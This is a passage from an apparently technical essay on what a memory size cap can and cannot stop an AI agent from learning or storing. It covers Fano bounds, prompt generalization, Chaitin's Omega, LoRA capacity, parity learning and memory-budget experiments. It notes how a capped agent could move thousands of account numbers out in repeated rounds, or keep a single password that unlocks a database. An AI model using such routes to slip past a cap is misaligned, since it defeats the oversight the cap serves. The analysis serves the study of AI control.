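Even three bits overstates what the bound requires, because *q* in the formula is the best score an agent without memory could get, and GPT-4o's 19% is only its score with one particular set of instructions. If a developer had put the brute-force program into the standing instructions, GPT-4o would probably have scored about 99% without remembering anything. That would make *q* about 99%, leaving almost no improvement for the bound to limit. The bound restricts an agent only where nobody could have known in advance what its notes should contain, as with the random code. That excludes any skill that works the same way every time, because somebody could have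 written the right note before the agent's first session.

### Information about past experience

A store of *n* bits can hold at most *n* bits of information about the agent's past. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*E*; *M*) is the average number of bits by which knowing the memory *M* reduces uncertainty about the experience *E*. It cannot exceed the amount of information in the memory, so *I*(*E*; *M*) ≤ *n*.

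The model cannot add to this amount by interpreting the notes. According to the data processing inequality, a standard result that Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain in their survey, processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source. If *B* is the agent's later behaviour, and the past can influence it only through the store, then:

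*I*(*E*; *B*) ≤ *I*(*E*; *M*) ≤ *n*

A large model's weights contain a lot of information about how banks number their accounts in general, but not the random digits of a particular customer's account. The agent can get those digits only from the store or something else it can read.

Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum rate of error. If an agent has to identify which of *K* equally likely possibilities is true, its probability of being wrong is at least:

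1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *K*

Here *I* is the information, in bits, that the agent's answer carries about the truth. The agent starts with log₂ *K* bits of uncertainty, and it can be right most of the time only if it has received nearly that much information.

A four-digit code has about 13.3 bits of uncertainty. By Fano's inequality, an agent with 5 bits of information about the code must get it wrong at least 55% of the time. The guessing argument gives a much stronger bound here, an error rate of at least 99.68%, but Fano's inequality also applies when only the average amount of information is limited.

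Limiting the average number of bits an agent stores is a much weaker constraint than limiting the maximum. Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible codes, about a million, and the agent writes down all 20 bits of the code one time in twenty and otherwise leaves its store blank. On average, its store carries one bit of information about the code. The agent still opens the lock about 5% of the time, within the 10% that Fano's inequality permits. A strict cap of one bit would limit its chance to about two in a million. Dwork and colleagues similarly warn that a bound on mutual information does not by itself keep very unlikely events very unlikely. A rule that limited the average size of many agents' stores would therefore allow a few of them to hold complete secrets.

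The information bound also applies to the store at a single moment. A random eight-digit account number contains about 26.6 bits, so 17,600 bits can hold 662 of them in a given order. If the agent can copy those numbers outside the bank in its next session, it can then refill the store with the next 662. It would move a list of 10,000 numbers in 16 rounds without exceeding the cap.

The bound also does not limit the results of computation. An agent might spend a night working out a good strategy for a puzzle whose rules it already knew, then write the strategy in a note. Because the strategy follows from the rules, the note contains no information, in this sense, about what happened to the agent, but it saves the agent a night's work the next time.

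### From old examples to new ones

An agent that does well on the tasks it has practised may have learned a general method or merely stored the answers. A small memory limits how much it can gain by storing answers, and statistical methods can turn that limit into a guarantee about its performance on new tasks.

The derivation starts with a store whose contents somebody fixed in advance. Test it on *m* examples, drawn independently from the same source as the tasks the agent will face later. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than ε is at most:

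e^(−2*m*ε²)

A learning agent does not fix the contents in advance. It chooses among 2ⁿ possible contents after seeing the examples, and it may choose one that merely had good luck with them. The probability that at least one of the 2ⁿ is misleading by more than ε is no greater than the sum of their individual probabilities:

2ⁿ × e^(−2*m*ε²)

Setting this equal to a small number *d* and solving for ε gives:

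ε = √((*n* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / (2*m*))

With probability at least 1 − *d*, the true error rate exceeds the observed one by at most ε, whatever memory contents the agent chose. Replacing ln(1/*d*) with ln(2/*d*) limits the difference in both directions and changes ε only slightly.

The 26-byte update is 208 bits, and the GSM8K training set has 7,500 examples. With these sizes and *d* = 0.05, ε ≈ 0.10 in either version of the formula. If such an update got 91% of its training problems right, then under the formula's assumptions it would get at least about 81% of new problems from the same source right.

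The best-scoring store may have done well only by luck, which is more likely when there are more stores to choose from and less likely when there are more examples. Imagine 1,024 stores, all of which make the agent answer yes-or-no questions at random. On a test of 20 questions, the best store will probably get at least 17 right, and an agent that chose it would seem to have learned something. On a test of 7,500 questions, the best store will almost certainly score below 53%.

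The next table shows how many examples the formula requires for a difference of at most 10 percentage points, again with *d* = 0.05.

| Contents of the store | Size | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| A choice among 32 options | 5 bits | about 320 |
| The 26-byte update | 208 bits | about 7,400 |
| A 350-byte program | 2,800 bits | about 97,000 |
| A full notes file in Hermes Agent | 17,600 bits | about 610,000 |

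This formula guarantees nothing for an agent that has filled its notes file after a few hundred tasks. The notes may still work well on new tasks, as GPT-4o's program for the Game of 24 did. The bound is so weak because the formula treats all texts of the same length alike, including random strings of letters.

### Giving likely texts a shorter code

Some notes are much more plausible than others before the agent has seen any examples. A language model can use this to compress a note to about log₂(1/*P*) bits, where *P* is the probability the model assigns to it, as in the measurements by Vergara-Browne and colleagues. This compressed length can replace *n*, so the guarantee depends on how improbable the note is rather than how many characters it has.

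Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, tried both ways of counting on CLIP, a fixed model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. Rewording the descriptions can improve CLIP's accuracy, and this amounts to choosing a short text to suit a set of training images. With hand-written descriptions of the thousand categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, CLIP misclassified 25.6% of test images. Counting all possible texts of the same length gave an upper limit of 44.8% on the error rate. Using a language model's probabilities lowered that limit to 31.9%, about six points above the measured error.

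Akinwande and colleagues also tested whether short texts could memorise. They gave some training images random wrong labels and searched for the descriptions that best fitted those labels. As the share of wrong labels grew, accuracy on the training and test images fell together. Descriptions of five tokens per category could not memorise random labels, although a neural network with millions of trainable weights can.

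The guarantees become weak when there are few examples. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) note in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* that earlier bounds for prompts were useless below about 1,000 examples. They prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech and tested prompts on at most 160 examples. They told the language model what the prompt was for before calculating each prompt's probability, which made sensible prompts much more probable.

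The prompt with the best guarantee was "Is this hate speech?", whose probability corresponds to about 25 bits. It was wrong on 13.1% of the training examples and 11.2% of the test examples. A search that aimed only at accuracy produced a long prompt of about 120 bits that listed protected characteristics. It made fewer errors on the training examples (8.7%) but more on the test examples (14.1%). The short prompt generalized better, as the theory would suggest, but one pair of prompts on a small dataset is weak evidence.

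Madras and colleagues report a guaranteed error rate of at most 46.8% for the short prompt, but they seem to have left out a factor of two. Their printed formula gives about 61% with their own figures, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. Even 46.8% is about four times the measured error.

How much information the text contains about the particular training examples matters more than its length. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) bounds the average difference between observed and true error using the mutual information *I* between the *m* training examples and what the learner produces from them. For error rates, the difference is on average at most √(*I* ln 2 / (2*m*)), with *I* in bits. A cap of *n* bits guarantees that *I* is at most *n*, but *I* may be far lower, so the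 bound can be small even for a long note.

### Why the model has to be independent of the examples

The formula requires that the model and the encoding be fixed independently of the examples. Without this condition, its bound can be badly wrong. For example, someone could collect 7,500 problems, write a decoder that contains all the answers, and have it output them whenever the store contains a 1. The store would hold one bit and the observed error would be zero, so the formula would put the error rate on new problems below 2%. But the decoder would fail on every new problem, because it contains only the answers to the old ones.

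The same problem arises in a milder form when a language model's original training data included the examples. Qwen's training data may have included problems similar to those Morris and colleagues used, so the figure of 0.10 is an illustration, not a proven guarantee for their update. Akinwande and colleagues make the same reservation about CLIP, whose training data are not public. Choices that experimenters make after seeing results, such as the learning rate, also add to the bit count. In the TinyLoRA experiment, about 13 extra bits would cover these choices and would raise ε only from 0.099 to 0.102.

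The condition allows the model to have prior knowledge. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) imagine a referee who fell asleep when the test data was created and knows everything humanity knew up to then. They ask how many bits this referee would need to reproduce a published image classifier. Researchers had tuned such classifiers on the same ImageNet images for years, so there was reason to suspect that the published scores were partly luck.

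ResNet-152, a classifier with tens of millions of weights, needs a description of only 426 bits by their count. That assumes the referee already knows an earlier network, AlexNet, which its designers may have developed without these images. On 50,000 images, ResNet-152 had an error rate of 4.49%, and the guarantee for new images was 7.39%. Without the assumption about AlexNet, the description takes 729 bits and the guarantee is 8.49%. (Arora and Zhang use a sharper formula for low error rates, which vary less by chance. The simple one gives about 10% for 426 bits.)

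An agent's fixed model serves as the referee. It can be any size and contain any amount of knowledge, provided that it learned nothing from the examples in question.

Other conditions are harder for an agent to meet. The examples must be independent, but an agent's tasks come in sequence and often depend on its earlier actions. The observed error must be measured by testing the final notes on all *m* examples, but an agent usually rewrites its notes as it works, without retesting them on earlier tasks. The guarantee also covers only new tasks from the same source. If an update does well on school-level word problems, the guarantee doesn't extend to olympiad problems or to running a server.

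Someone who has fresh examples can test the notes on them. With 1,000 new tasks and notes that no longer change, the same formula with *n* = 0 gives a margin of about 4 percentage points, regardless of the size of the store. The bound is mainly useful when fresh examples are scarce, and for explaining how a memory cap affects learning.

An agent with unlimited storage can score well on past tasks by recording each answer. An agent with 208 bits can record the answers to at most 208 unrelated yes-or-no questions, so if it does well on thousands of questions, it must have found a rule that covers most of them. It may find no such rule and do badly on both old and new tasks. But if a small store raises an agent's score on many old tasks, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new ones than the same improvement from a large store, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use a cap as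 a restraint.

### Advice strings and Chaitin's Omega

Under the guessing bound, one bit can double the chance of success. On a question that no computer program can answer, this can raise the chance from one half to certainty. Complexity theory, the study of the resources that computation requires, calls such help an advice string. This is an extra input to a computer that may depend on the length of the ordinary input but not on its contents.

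A unary problem is one whose inputs consist only of 1s, such as 1, 11 and 111. Each length has exactly one input, so one bit of advice per length can be the answer. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, a string of *k* ones can stand for the question of whether program number *k* ever finishes. Turing proved that this question, known as the halting problem, is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. A computer given the right advice bit for each length can answer it by reading that bit.

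The bit answers only one question, so it adds less ability than it seems to. The computer needs a thousand bits to cover the first thousand programs in this way.

A different encoding needs only 10 bits to record which of the first thousand programs eventually finish. It stores just the number that do. The computer runs all thousand side by side until that many have finished, and the rest never will. The number is between 0 and 1,000, so it fits into 10 bits, which can represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different values.

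Chaitin's Omega (Ω), named after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, extends this trick to programs of every length. It uses a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. Omega is the probability that a program made of random bits eventually halts:

Ω = sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* that halt

The first *n* bits of Omega are enough to determine which programs of up to *n* bits halt. To find them, a computer runs all programs in parallel, giving each a little more time in every round. Whenever a program halts, the computer adds 2^(−length) to a running total, where length is the program's length in bits. It stops when the total reaches the number given by the first *n* bits of Omega. Any program of at most *n* bits that is still running will never halt, because halting would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Omega.

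Suppose Omega began with 0.101 in binary, so that it lay between 0.625 and 0.75. Once the running total had reached 0.625, another halting program of three bits or fewer would add at least 0.125, bringing the total to 0.75 or more, which is greater than Omega.

The number of programs grows exponentially with *n*, so *n* bits of Omega settle far more than *n* questions. Hermes Agent's notes file has room for 17,600 bits of Omega, enough to determine whether each program of up to 2,200 bytes in the chosen language halts. One such program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it found one. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or refute since 1742, is that no such number exists. A notes file containing those bits would settle it, along with any other conjecture that a program of that size could refute by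 finding a counterexample.

These examples rule out a general theorem that "an agent with *n* bits of memory can solve at most a certain number of problems". A valid theorem would also have to restrict the computation or the kind of problem. For some problems, such as parity learning, too little memory provably makes learning slow.

The examples don't show that a real agent could fill its notes with anything so powerful. No program can compute the bits of Omega one after another, so an agent could not work them out, and ordinary experience would not supply them. The time needed to use them also grows with the number of bits, faster than any function a program can compute. A language model in an agent takes a limited number of steps in each session, and its developer can measure and restrict that number.

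Useful advice does exist on a practical scale. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number is prime using a short calculation with a second number, called a base. Some composite numbers pass the test with some bases, so programmers often try several at random. But the bases 2, 7 and 61, which fit into three bytes, are enough to detect every composite among the more than four billion numbers of up to 32 bits. Finding these bases took a search, but any computer that stores them can now give a correct answer almost instantly.

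Cryptographers cannot know which advice strings exist that would help an attacker, so they often require a cipher to withstand attackers who hold any advice string of moderate length, however much computation it took to find.

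## What cannot be compressed, and where a size limit does hold

A cipher can withstand such attackers because its users choose the key at random after the advice has been prepared. A 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes in any store. A larger model cannot reduce that size, because nothing in its training makes one key more likely than another. Such information is incompressible, meaning that its shortest description, given the fixed model, is about as long as the information itself.

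Nearly all random strings are incompressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter. So for any decoder fixed in advance, fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that much shorter.

Much of what an agent encounters at work is at least partly random in this sense, including passwords, customer numbers, a company's server names, and the details of a person's account. A size cap limits how many such details the agent can keep, however capable its model is.

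### Two hundred customers or one rule

Suppose a bank's agent tries to save customer records in a memory of 2,200 bytes (17,600 bits). The table is for the case where the fields are independent and the model has already learned how common each name is.

| Field | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Name | one in a million, on average | 19.9 |
| Date of birth | any day in a period of 70 years | 14.6 |
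| Account number | eight random digits | 26.6 |
| Balance | any amount below $100,000, to the cent | 23.3 |
| Whole record | | 84.4 |

At 84.4 bits per record, the store can hold about 208 customers' records. It could hold only 52 if they were written as ordinary text, with about 42 characters per line. Sorting the records would raise the limit to only about 225, because the agent then wouldn't have to store their order. If the bank has 10,000 customers, their records contain about 105,000 bytes of information, 48 times the size of the store.

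A rule that covers every customer can be much shorter than a list of their balances. "Refuse a withdrawal above the balance unless the account has been open two years" is about 80 characters long and works for any number of customers. The rule doesn't contain the balances, so the agent has to look them up in the bank's database whenever it applies the rule.

How much the agent has to store also depends on what it will have to decide. If the only question is whether each of the 10,000 customers may borrow money, one bit per customer is enough, and the whole list fits into 1,250 bytes. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proves that, for a given question, two histories can share one memory state without serious loss if some action is nearly optimal for both. The memory therefore needs only enough states to separate histories that call for different actions. The theorem covers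 only the memory that the agent consults after it has seen the question, not the archive from which it prepares that memory.

An agent that writes notes for a later session usually doesn't know what question it will have to answer. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a survey of memory compression, estimates the extra memory this requires as the entropy of the question. That estimate is far too low for a bank's agent that will need one yes-or-no fact about whichever of 10,000 customers applies for a loan. The choice of customer has an entropy of about 13 bits. But an agent that knows which customer will apply needs to store one bit, while an agent that doesn't know needs up to 10,000. The survey is still right that memory compresses well for summaries and classification but badly for exact retrieval.

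Approximate knowledge takes less memory than exact knowledge. If the bank had 100,000 customers and the yes-or-no answers were random, the agent could store 17,600 answers, guess the rest, and be right about 59% of the time. Rate–distortion theory, which deals with compression that allows some errors, shows that a better encoding of the same size could raise this to about 74%.

### How many bits a trained adapter can hold

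An agent's store might also contain trained weights, and it is harder to judge how much information these hold than it is for text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured this for adapters, the small sets of trained numbers that LoRA adds to a fixed model. The adapters were trained on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence 704.

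A sequence to which the adapted model assigns probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, and Tan and colleagues count the saving as memorised information:

memorised bits = max(0, 704 − log₂(1/*p*))

A sequence that the adapted model can encode in 100 bits therefore counts as 604 bits of memory.

Using random data isolates what the adapters have stored. With ordinary text, an adapter may predict a training sentence better because it has stored the sentence or because it has learned something about the language, and nobody can separate the two exactly. Random sequences have no common pattern, so any saving must come from storage. As a check, Tan and colleagues tested 1,024 sequences that the adapters had not seen and found savings of less than a quarter of a bit per sequence.

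They increased the amount of data until the adapter could hold no more. One adapter with 197,000 trained parameters stored about 620,000 bits whether the training data contained 1.4 million or 2.9 million bits, and 653,000 when it contained 5.8 million. On a small model, different adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter after the longest training. Adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because the amounts stored were still rising slowly when training ended and a better training method might store more.

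A common adapter size for a 7-billion-parameter model is about 40 million trained numbers. By Tan and colleagues' estimate, such an adapter could hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data, at 2 bits per number. That would be enough for nearly 950,000 of the bank's customer records.

The fixed model's knowledge didn't help with this kind of storage. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a model with random weights and to one trained on Wikipedia text, and in both cases let training adjust the overall scale of the model's outputs. The adapter stored 3.23 bits per number on the random model and 2.96 on the trained one. In elicitation, by contrast, a 26-byte update raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores in mathematics, though 26 bytes can hold at most seven eight-digit account numbers under any encoding.

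The training method also affects what an adapter stores. Tan and colleagues hid random codes in the training data for a question-answering task. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% in the eight-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none of it, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly and so had almost no successes to learn from. On three-digit addition, both methods reached about 94% accuracy or slightly more. Excluding what the adapters learned about addition in general, supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits of information on its 2,000 training examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. The adapters needed very little information about individual sums to improve at addition, but they had to store the codes digit by digit.

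### Tasks that require memorising rare cases

A learner may have to store account numbers because somebody might ask for them later. More surprisingly, it may also have to store individual cases just to make good predictions. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, analysed tasks with a long tail, where a few kinds of case are common and a great many are rare. In photographs of birds, for example, many species, angles and backgrounds each appear only a few times.

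Suppose a classifier has seen exactly one picture of a certain kind. Remembering its label helps if that kind is common enough to appear once or twice in the next batch, but is useless if the kind is so rare that it never turns up again. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has to remember the label in both cases to get close to the best possible accuracy. In Feldman's numerical example, with 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

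*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves that some tasks require a learner to store nearly complete examples, including irrelevant details. In one of these tasks, every group of cases has a few fixed features, and the rest are random. A learner that has seen only one example from a group cannot tell which features are fixed, so it has to keep most of the example to recognise the next member of the group.

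More data reduces this need. If 10,000 groups are equally common, about 3,700 cases in a sample of 10,000 will be the only one from their group, compared with about five in a sample of 100,000. Once the learner has seen several members of a group, it can identify the features they share and forget the rest. Brown and colleagues found that, for some of these tasks, the final classifier can then be exponentially smaller.

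Both results assume that the learner cannot work out the rare cases from the common ones or from prior knowledge. Brown and colleagues point out that a learner that already knew the data distribution could ignore the examples. They also assume that the groups are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends the theory, but according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is still unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

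An agent with a large model often has the prior knowledge. It can recognise a rare bird without notes because its training included descriptions of that species. But its training did not cover the faults of a company's own machines, and each fault may have a different cause. A technical support agent that has seen 500 unusual faults once each, but can store only 50, must discard 450 of them without knowing which will recur.

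### Raz's theorem on learning parities

In these examples, the learner needs space to store its final knowledge. In other tasks, the final knowledge is short, but the learner needs much more space while learning it. Raz (2016) proved this for parity learning in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*.

A learner has to find out which of 1,000 switches are connected to a lamp. The lamp is on if an odd number of the connected switches are on. At each step, the learner sees a random setting of all 1,000 switches and whether the lamp is on. The answer is a string of *n* = 1,000 bits, one per switch.

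Each observation is an equation about the unknown string, and about 1,000 independent equations determine it. A computer can solve them quickly by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for systems of linear equations, but it has to store the equations until it has enough, and each contains about 1,000 bits. Raz describes a more compact version that simplifies the equations as they arrive. For a string of *n* bits, it stores only about *k* × (*n* − *k*) bits after *k* independent equations, which peaks at *n*²/4 halfway through.

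Another method needs hardly any memory because the learner stores little more than its current guess at the answer. It tests that guess on new observations and moves on to the next when one fails, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers to try.

Raz proved that no method can avoid this choice. Any learner with less than about *n*²/25 bits of memory needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with *n*. With fewer observations, its chance of finding the answer is exponentially small. For 1,000 switches, the amounts of memory are:

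| What the learner stores | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| The finished answer | 1,000 | 125 |
| Raz's threshold, *n*²/25 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Compact Gaussian elimination, *n*²/4 | 250,000 | 31,250 |
| 1,000 observations in full | 1,001,000 | about 125,000 |

The theorem describes how the requirement grows for large *n*, with an unspecified constant in the exponent, so it doesn't guarantee any particular number of observations for 1,000 switches. It also leaves open what a learner can do with between 5,000 and 31,250 bytes. A 2,200-byte store is below the threshold, although it could hold the answers to 17 of the 1,000-switch puzzles. A learner using compact elimination could solve puzzles of up to about 260 switches in that space.

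The theorem also assumes that the learner cannot choose the settings. An agent that can operate the switches can turn them on one at a time and record one bit for each, so it needs only 1,000 tests and slightly more than 125 bytes of memory.

Raz used the theorem to design an encryption scheme whose security rests entirely on a limit on the eavesdropper's memory. Two people share a secret string of *n* bits and encrypt each bit of a message with the parity that the string gives for a fresh random setting. An eavesdropper who has seen many earlier settings and their parities still cannot predict the next parity if the eavesdropper has less than *n*²/25 bits of memory and the two people don't use the scheme an exponential number of times.

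### Memory for learning and memory for the result

Learning can take much more memory than storing what was learned, even in problems more ordinary than parity. Brown, Bun and Smith (2022), in *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models*, studied tasks like the following. A factory has 100 kinds of machine with 1,000 settings each, and each kind fails when one particular setting is on. A list of the settings that cause failures takes about 10 bits per kind of machine, or 125 bytes in all. To find these settings from a small number of observations, the learner has to keep track of every setting that could still be a cause. At one bit per setting for each kind of machine, this takes 12,500 bytes.

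With ten times as many observations, the learner could check 100 settings at a time and use about a tenth of the memory. Brown, Bun and Smith proved that this trade-off is close to the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. The required memory is inversely proportional to the number of observations, so a memory cap delays this kind of learning much less than it delays parity learning.

The effect of a cap on an agent's store depends on when the observations arrive. If all 1,000 observations of the lamp are available in one session, the agent can keep them in its context window or a temporary file. In hexadecimal, they take up about 250,000 characters, few enough to fit in the largest context windows of current models. The agent can then solve the equations with a short program and save the 125-byte answer, which fits easily within a 2,200-byte cap on the store.

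If the agent sees one observation a day and starts a new session each time, it can carry evidence from one day to the next only in the store. Raz's theorem then applies to the store, and learning can become impossible in practice, even though the answer would easily fit there.

This barrier is weaker when the learner can go back to old observations. Raz assumes that a learner cannot return to an observation it has not stored. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Lyu, Tal and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to learners that go through the same observations a fixed number of times. But the constants in its general theorem are so large that, even with two passes, the theorem gives no useful bound for 1,000 switches. The paper also describes a method that needs less memory as the number of passes grows. An agent with a complete log of its observations could load them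 all into one session.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems*, studied a setting closer to an agent with a fixed limit on its stored memory. Their learner has unlimited memory and computing power within each round, but can carry only a fixed number of bits to the next. It searches for a tiny region in a space with *d* dimensions, which is like searching for the right settings of *d* dials. In each round, it tries one point and learns a direction that separates that point from the region.

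Unlike Raz's learner, this one can choose what to try, but at high precision it still needs far more rounds if its memory is small. If it can carry only about enough bits to record one point, the number of rounds grows exponentially with a power of *d*. With roughly *d* times as much memory, known methods need rounds only in proportion to *d* and to the number of digits of precision. At low precision, extra memory doesn't help. The proven exponent is about the eighth root of *d*, which is only 2.4 for 1,000 dials, so this result is also informative mainly for very large problems. An agent may also try many points in one session, which would help it further.

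Some evidence is easy to accumulate in a small memory. *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures* (Garg, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) analyses the detection of a hidden group in a stream of random data. Suppose, for example, that each of 10,000 accounts is active at random in half of all hours, except that a secret group of 30 is active together in an extra 0.3% of hours. An agent with 12.5 megabytes of memory could store 10,000 hours of activity, which would contain enough information to find the group, although the search might take an impractical amount of computation.

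An agent with five bytes could instead keep one running total of all activity. After ten million hours, the group would have raised the total by about 450,000, nearly three times its standard deviation. Garg and colleagues show that no method with so little memory needs substantially fewer observations than a simple count, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total would show that a group exists, but not which accounts belong to it. Ten million hours is more than a thousand years, so the cap would work here unless the data arrived much faster.

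### Which kinds of learning a cap stops

A memory size limit is most reliable at preventing an agent from storing bulk records. Suppose an agent tries to log which of 50 rooms each of 200 employees is in during every hour of an eight-hour day. If their movements were random, each day's log would need about 9,000 bits, and a 2,200-byte store would be full within two days. People have habits, so a good encoding would let the store hold more days, but the agent still could not keep a detailed history of everyone for a year.

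Conclusions drawn from such records are harder to keep out. A list of ten suspects among 10,000 customers takes only 14 bytes. Whether the agent can compile it depends on how the evidence arrives. If it has to collect small hints over many sessions, it may need a running score for every customer, or 12,500 bytes at 10 bits each. If it can search the whole database in one session, it needs to save only the ten names.

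The cap also leaves room for most of what makes an agent more skilled, such as general rules, short programs and reminders that elicit an ability the model already has. It does not prevent the agent from storing a single valuable secret either. A store far too small for 10,000 customer records can easily hold a random 16-character password, which may give access to the database that contains those records.

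## How performance changes as the memory budget shrinks

With no store, an agent has to rely on its fixed model, and with unlimited storage it can keep everything it might need. Researchers have varied the size of an agent's memory in several experiments to see how ability changes between these extremes, but their results seem contradictory. Some agents lose almost no ability when their memory is halved, while others do worse than they would with no notes at all.

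The word "budget" can refer to two different limits. A size cap limits how much the agent can store, and so what it can carry from one session to the next. A context budget limits how much text the software shows the model at each step, but the store can be any size. In Hermes Agent the two limits coincide, because the software copies the whole notes file into every prompt. Many other agents keep a large store and search it for the few entries that seem relevant.

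### Cutting the store to a quarter

In *CrystalMem*, Wu and Huang (2026) limited the size of the memory store itself, in bytes. They tested agents using Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, in seven environments. Two test retrieval, two involve answering questions about long conversations, and two require the agent to act, by doing household tasks in the text game ALFWorld or using websites in WebArena. The seventh is an artificial environment where facts go out of date. Wu and Huang cut the budget from 100% to 75%, 50% and 25%, then raised it again in the same steps, while the agents kept working and writing new entries.

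| Method | What it does when space runs out | Share of earlier score kept at 25% (median) | Points still missing after the return to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least recently used | deletes the entries that have gone unused longest | 58.5% | 17.5 |
| Mem0 | summarises entries, then deletes what doesn't fit | 70.3% | 12.4 |
| One-way ladder | shortens entries in several stages | 75.5% | 10.1 |
| CURATOR | deletes the entries that seem to add least per byte | 79.0% | 6.6 |
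| CrystalMem | shortens entries in stages and can rebuild them | 84.1% | 1.1 |

CURATOR, an earlier method from the same research group, only deletes entries, but it outperformed two methods that compress them. This means that choosing which entries to keep can matter as much as compression.

These percentages are shares of the agent's total score. The comparison doesn't include an agent with an empty store, so we can't calculate how much of the memory's benefit remains at each budget. If an agent without notes scored half as much as one with all its notes, keeping 84% of the score would mean keeping only 68% of what the notes add.

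Wu and Huang also tested agents whose budget stayed constant throughout. CrystalMem needed 40% to 50% of the bytes to match CURATOR at full size. At 60%, it scored within 0.3 points of its own full-size result in every environment. Performance therefore barely changes above half the full budget, and most of the loss seems to occur between 40% and 25%. However, a constant budget and a sudden cut are slightly different tests.

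The length of the flat part probably depends on how much of the original store was repetitive or useless. An agent that wrote concise notes from the start would have less to spare, so it might start losing ability after a much smaller cut. A regulator therefore can't use these percentages to decide how many bytes to allow.

### Why deleted entries do not come back

Once the full budget had returned, agents using the four older methods levelled off at 71% to 89% of their earlier scores, while agents using CrystalMem reached 98%. Wu and Huang call this shortfall memory hysteresis, after the physics term for a system's dependence on its past as well as on present conditions. A larger budget gives the agent room for the deleted entries but does not restore them, so the agent can replace an entry only if it encounters the same information again.

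The paper derives a lower bound on the loss for any method that either keeps an entry whole or deletes it. Suppose entry *e* adds *uₑ* points to the final score, and the agent has a probability of at most *pₑ* of encountering its content again. Then:

expected loss ≥ sum of *uₑ* × (1 − *pₑ*) over all deleted entries

Suppose a cut to the memory budget removes 40 entries worth a quarter of a point each. If the agent has a 20% chance of relearning each one, it loses at least 8 points on average.

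The bound assumes that no entry is harmful, but real memory stores contain stale and misleading notes, and deleting those can help. In the experiments, the measured loss exceeded the estimated bound in about two thirds of 245 individual results. The bound applies to the average loss, so a single run can fall below it by chance.

CrystalMem avoids the problem by shortening an entry before resorting to deletion. It stores the shortened version with a list of key facts from the original. When space becomes available again, the model rebuilds the entry from the short version and related entries, and the software accepts the result only if it contains every fact on the list. The software rejected 6.9% of the entries rebuilt from lightly compressed versions and 27.5% of those rebuilt from the shortest ones. Without this check, the final score was 2.8 points lower. Without any rebuilding, the agents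 ended 6.5 points below their starting level, about the same as with CURATOR.

The model's only access to the agent's past was the shortened store, so the rebuilt entries can't contain more information about that past than the store did. The store at 25% therefore already held much of the information behind the later recovery, and the model only had to expand it. New experience also contributed, but agents using the other methods could store new experience too. A score measured at the lowest point can therefore understate the ability a small store makes possible.

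Lowering an agent's memory cap for a while to remove an ability may not remove it permanently. If the agent deletes notes to fit the cap, the loss may last, but if it compresses them, most of the ability can return when the cap rises. In a demonstration with a robot arm, after the cap was lowered and raised once, success was 89% of its earlier level with CrystalMem and 61% with deletion.

Using a larger model did not make up for deleted entries. In three of the environments, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 53.8 points after a cycle in which the software deleted the least recently used entries. Qwen2.5-3B, which has about one twenty-fourth as many parameters, averaged 60.3 with CrystalMem.

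### Recalling facts and carrying out tasks

In these experiments, cuts to the store affected factual recall and action by similar amounts, although the two require different kinds of notes. After a full cycle in which the least recently used entries were deleted, agents scored 70% to 74% as high as agents with an uncut store on the two conversation tests, and 63% to 70% as high on the two acting tests.

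*FlexA-Mem* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference by limiting only how much text GPT-5.4 mini receives at each step. The system keeps the agent's whole history word for word, divided into segments, and the model writes a record of at most 80 words for each segment. At each step, the prompt contains a timeline of these records, and the software fills the remaining room with original text.

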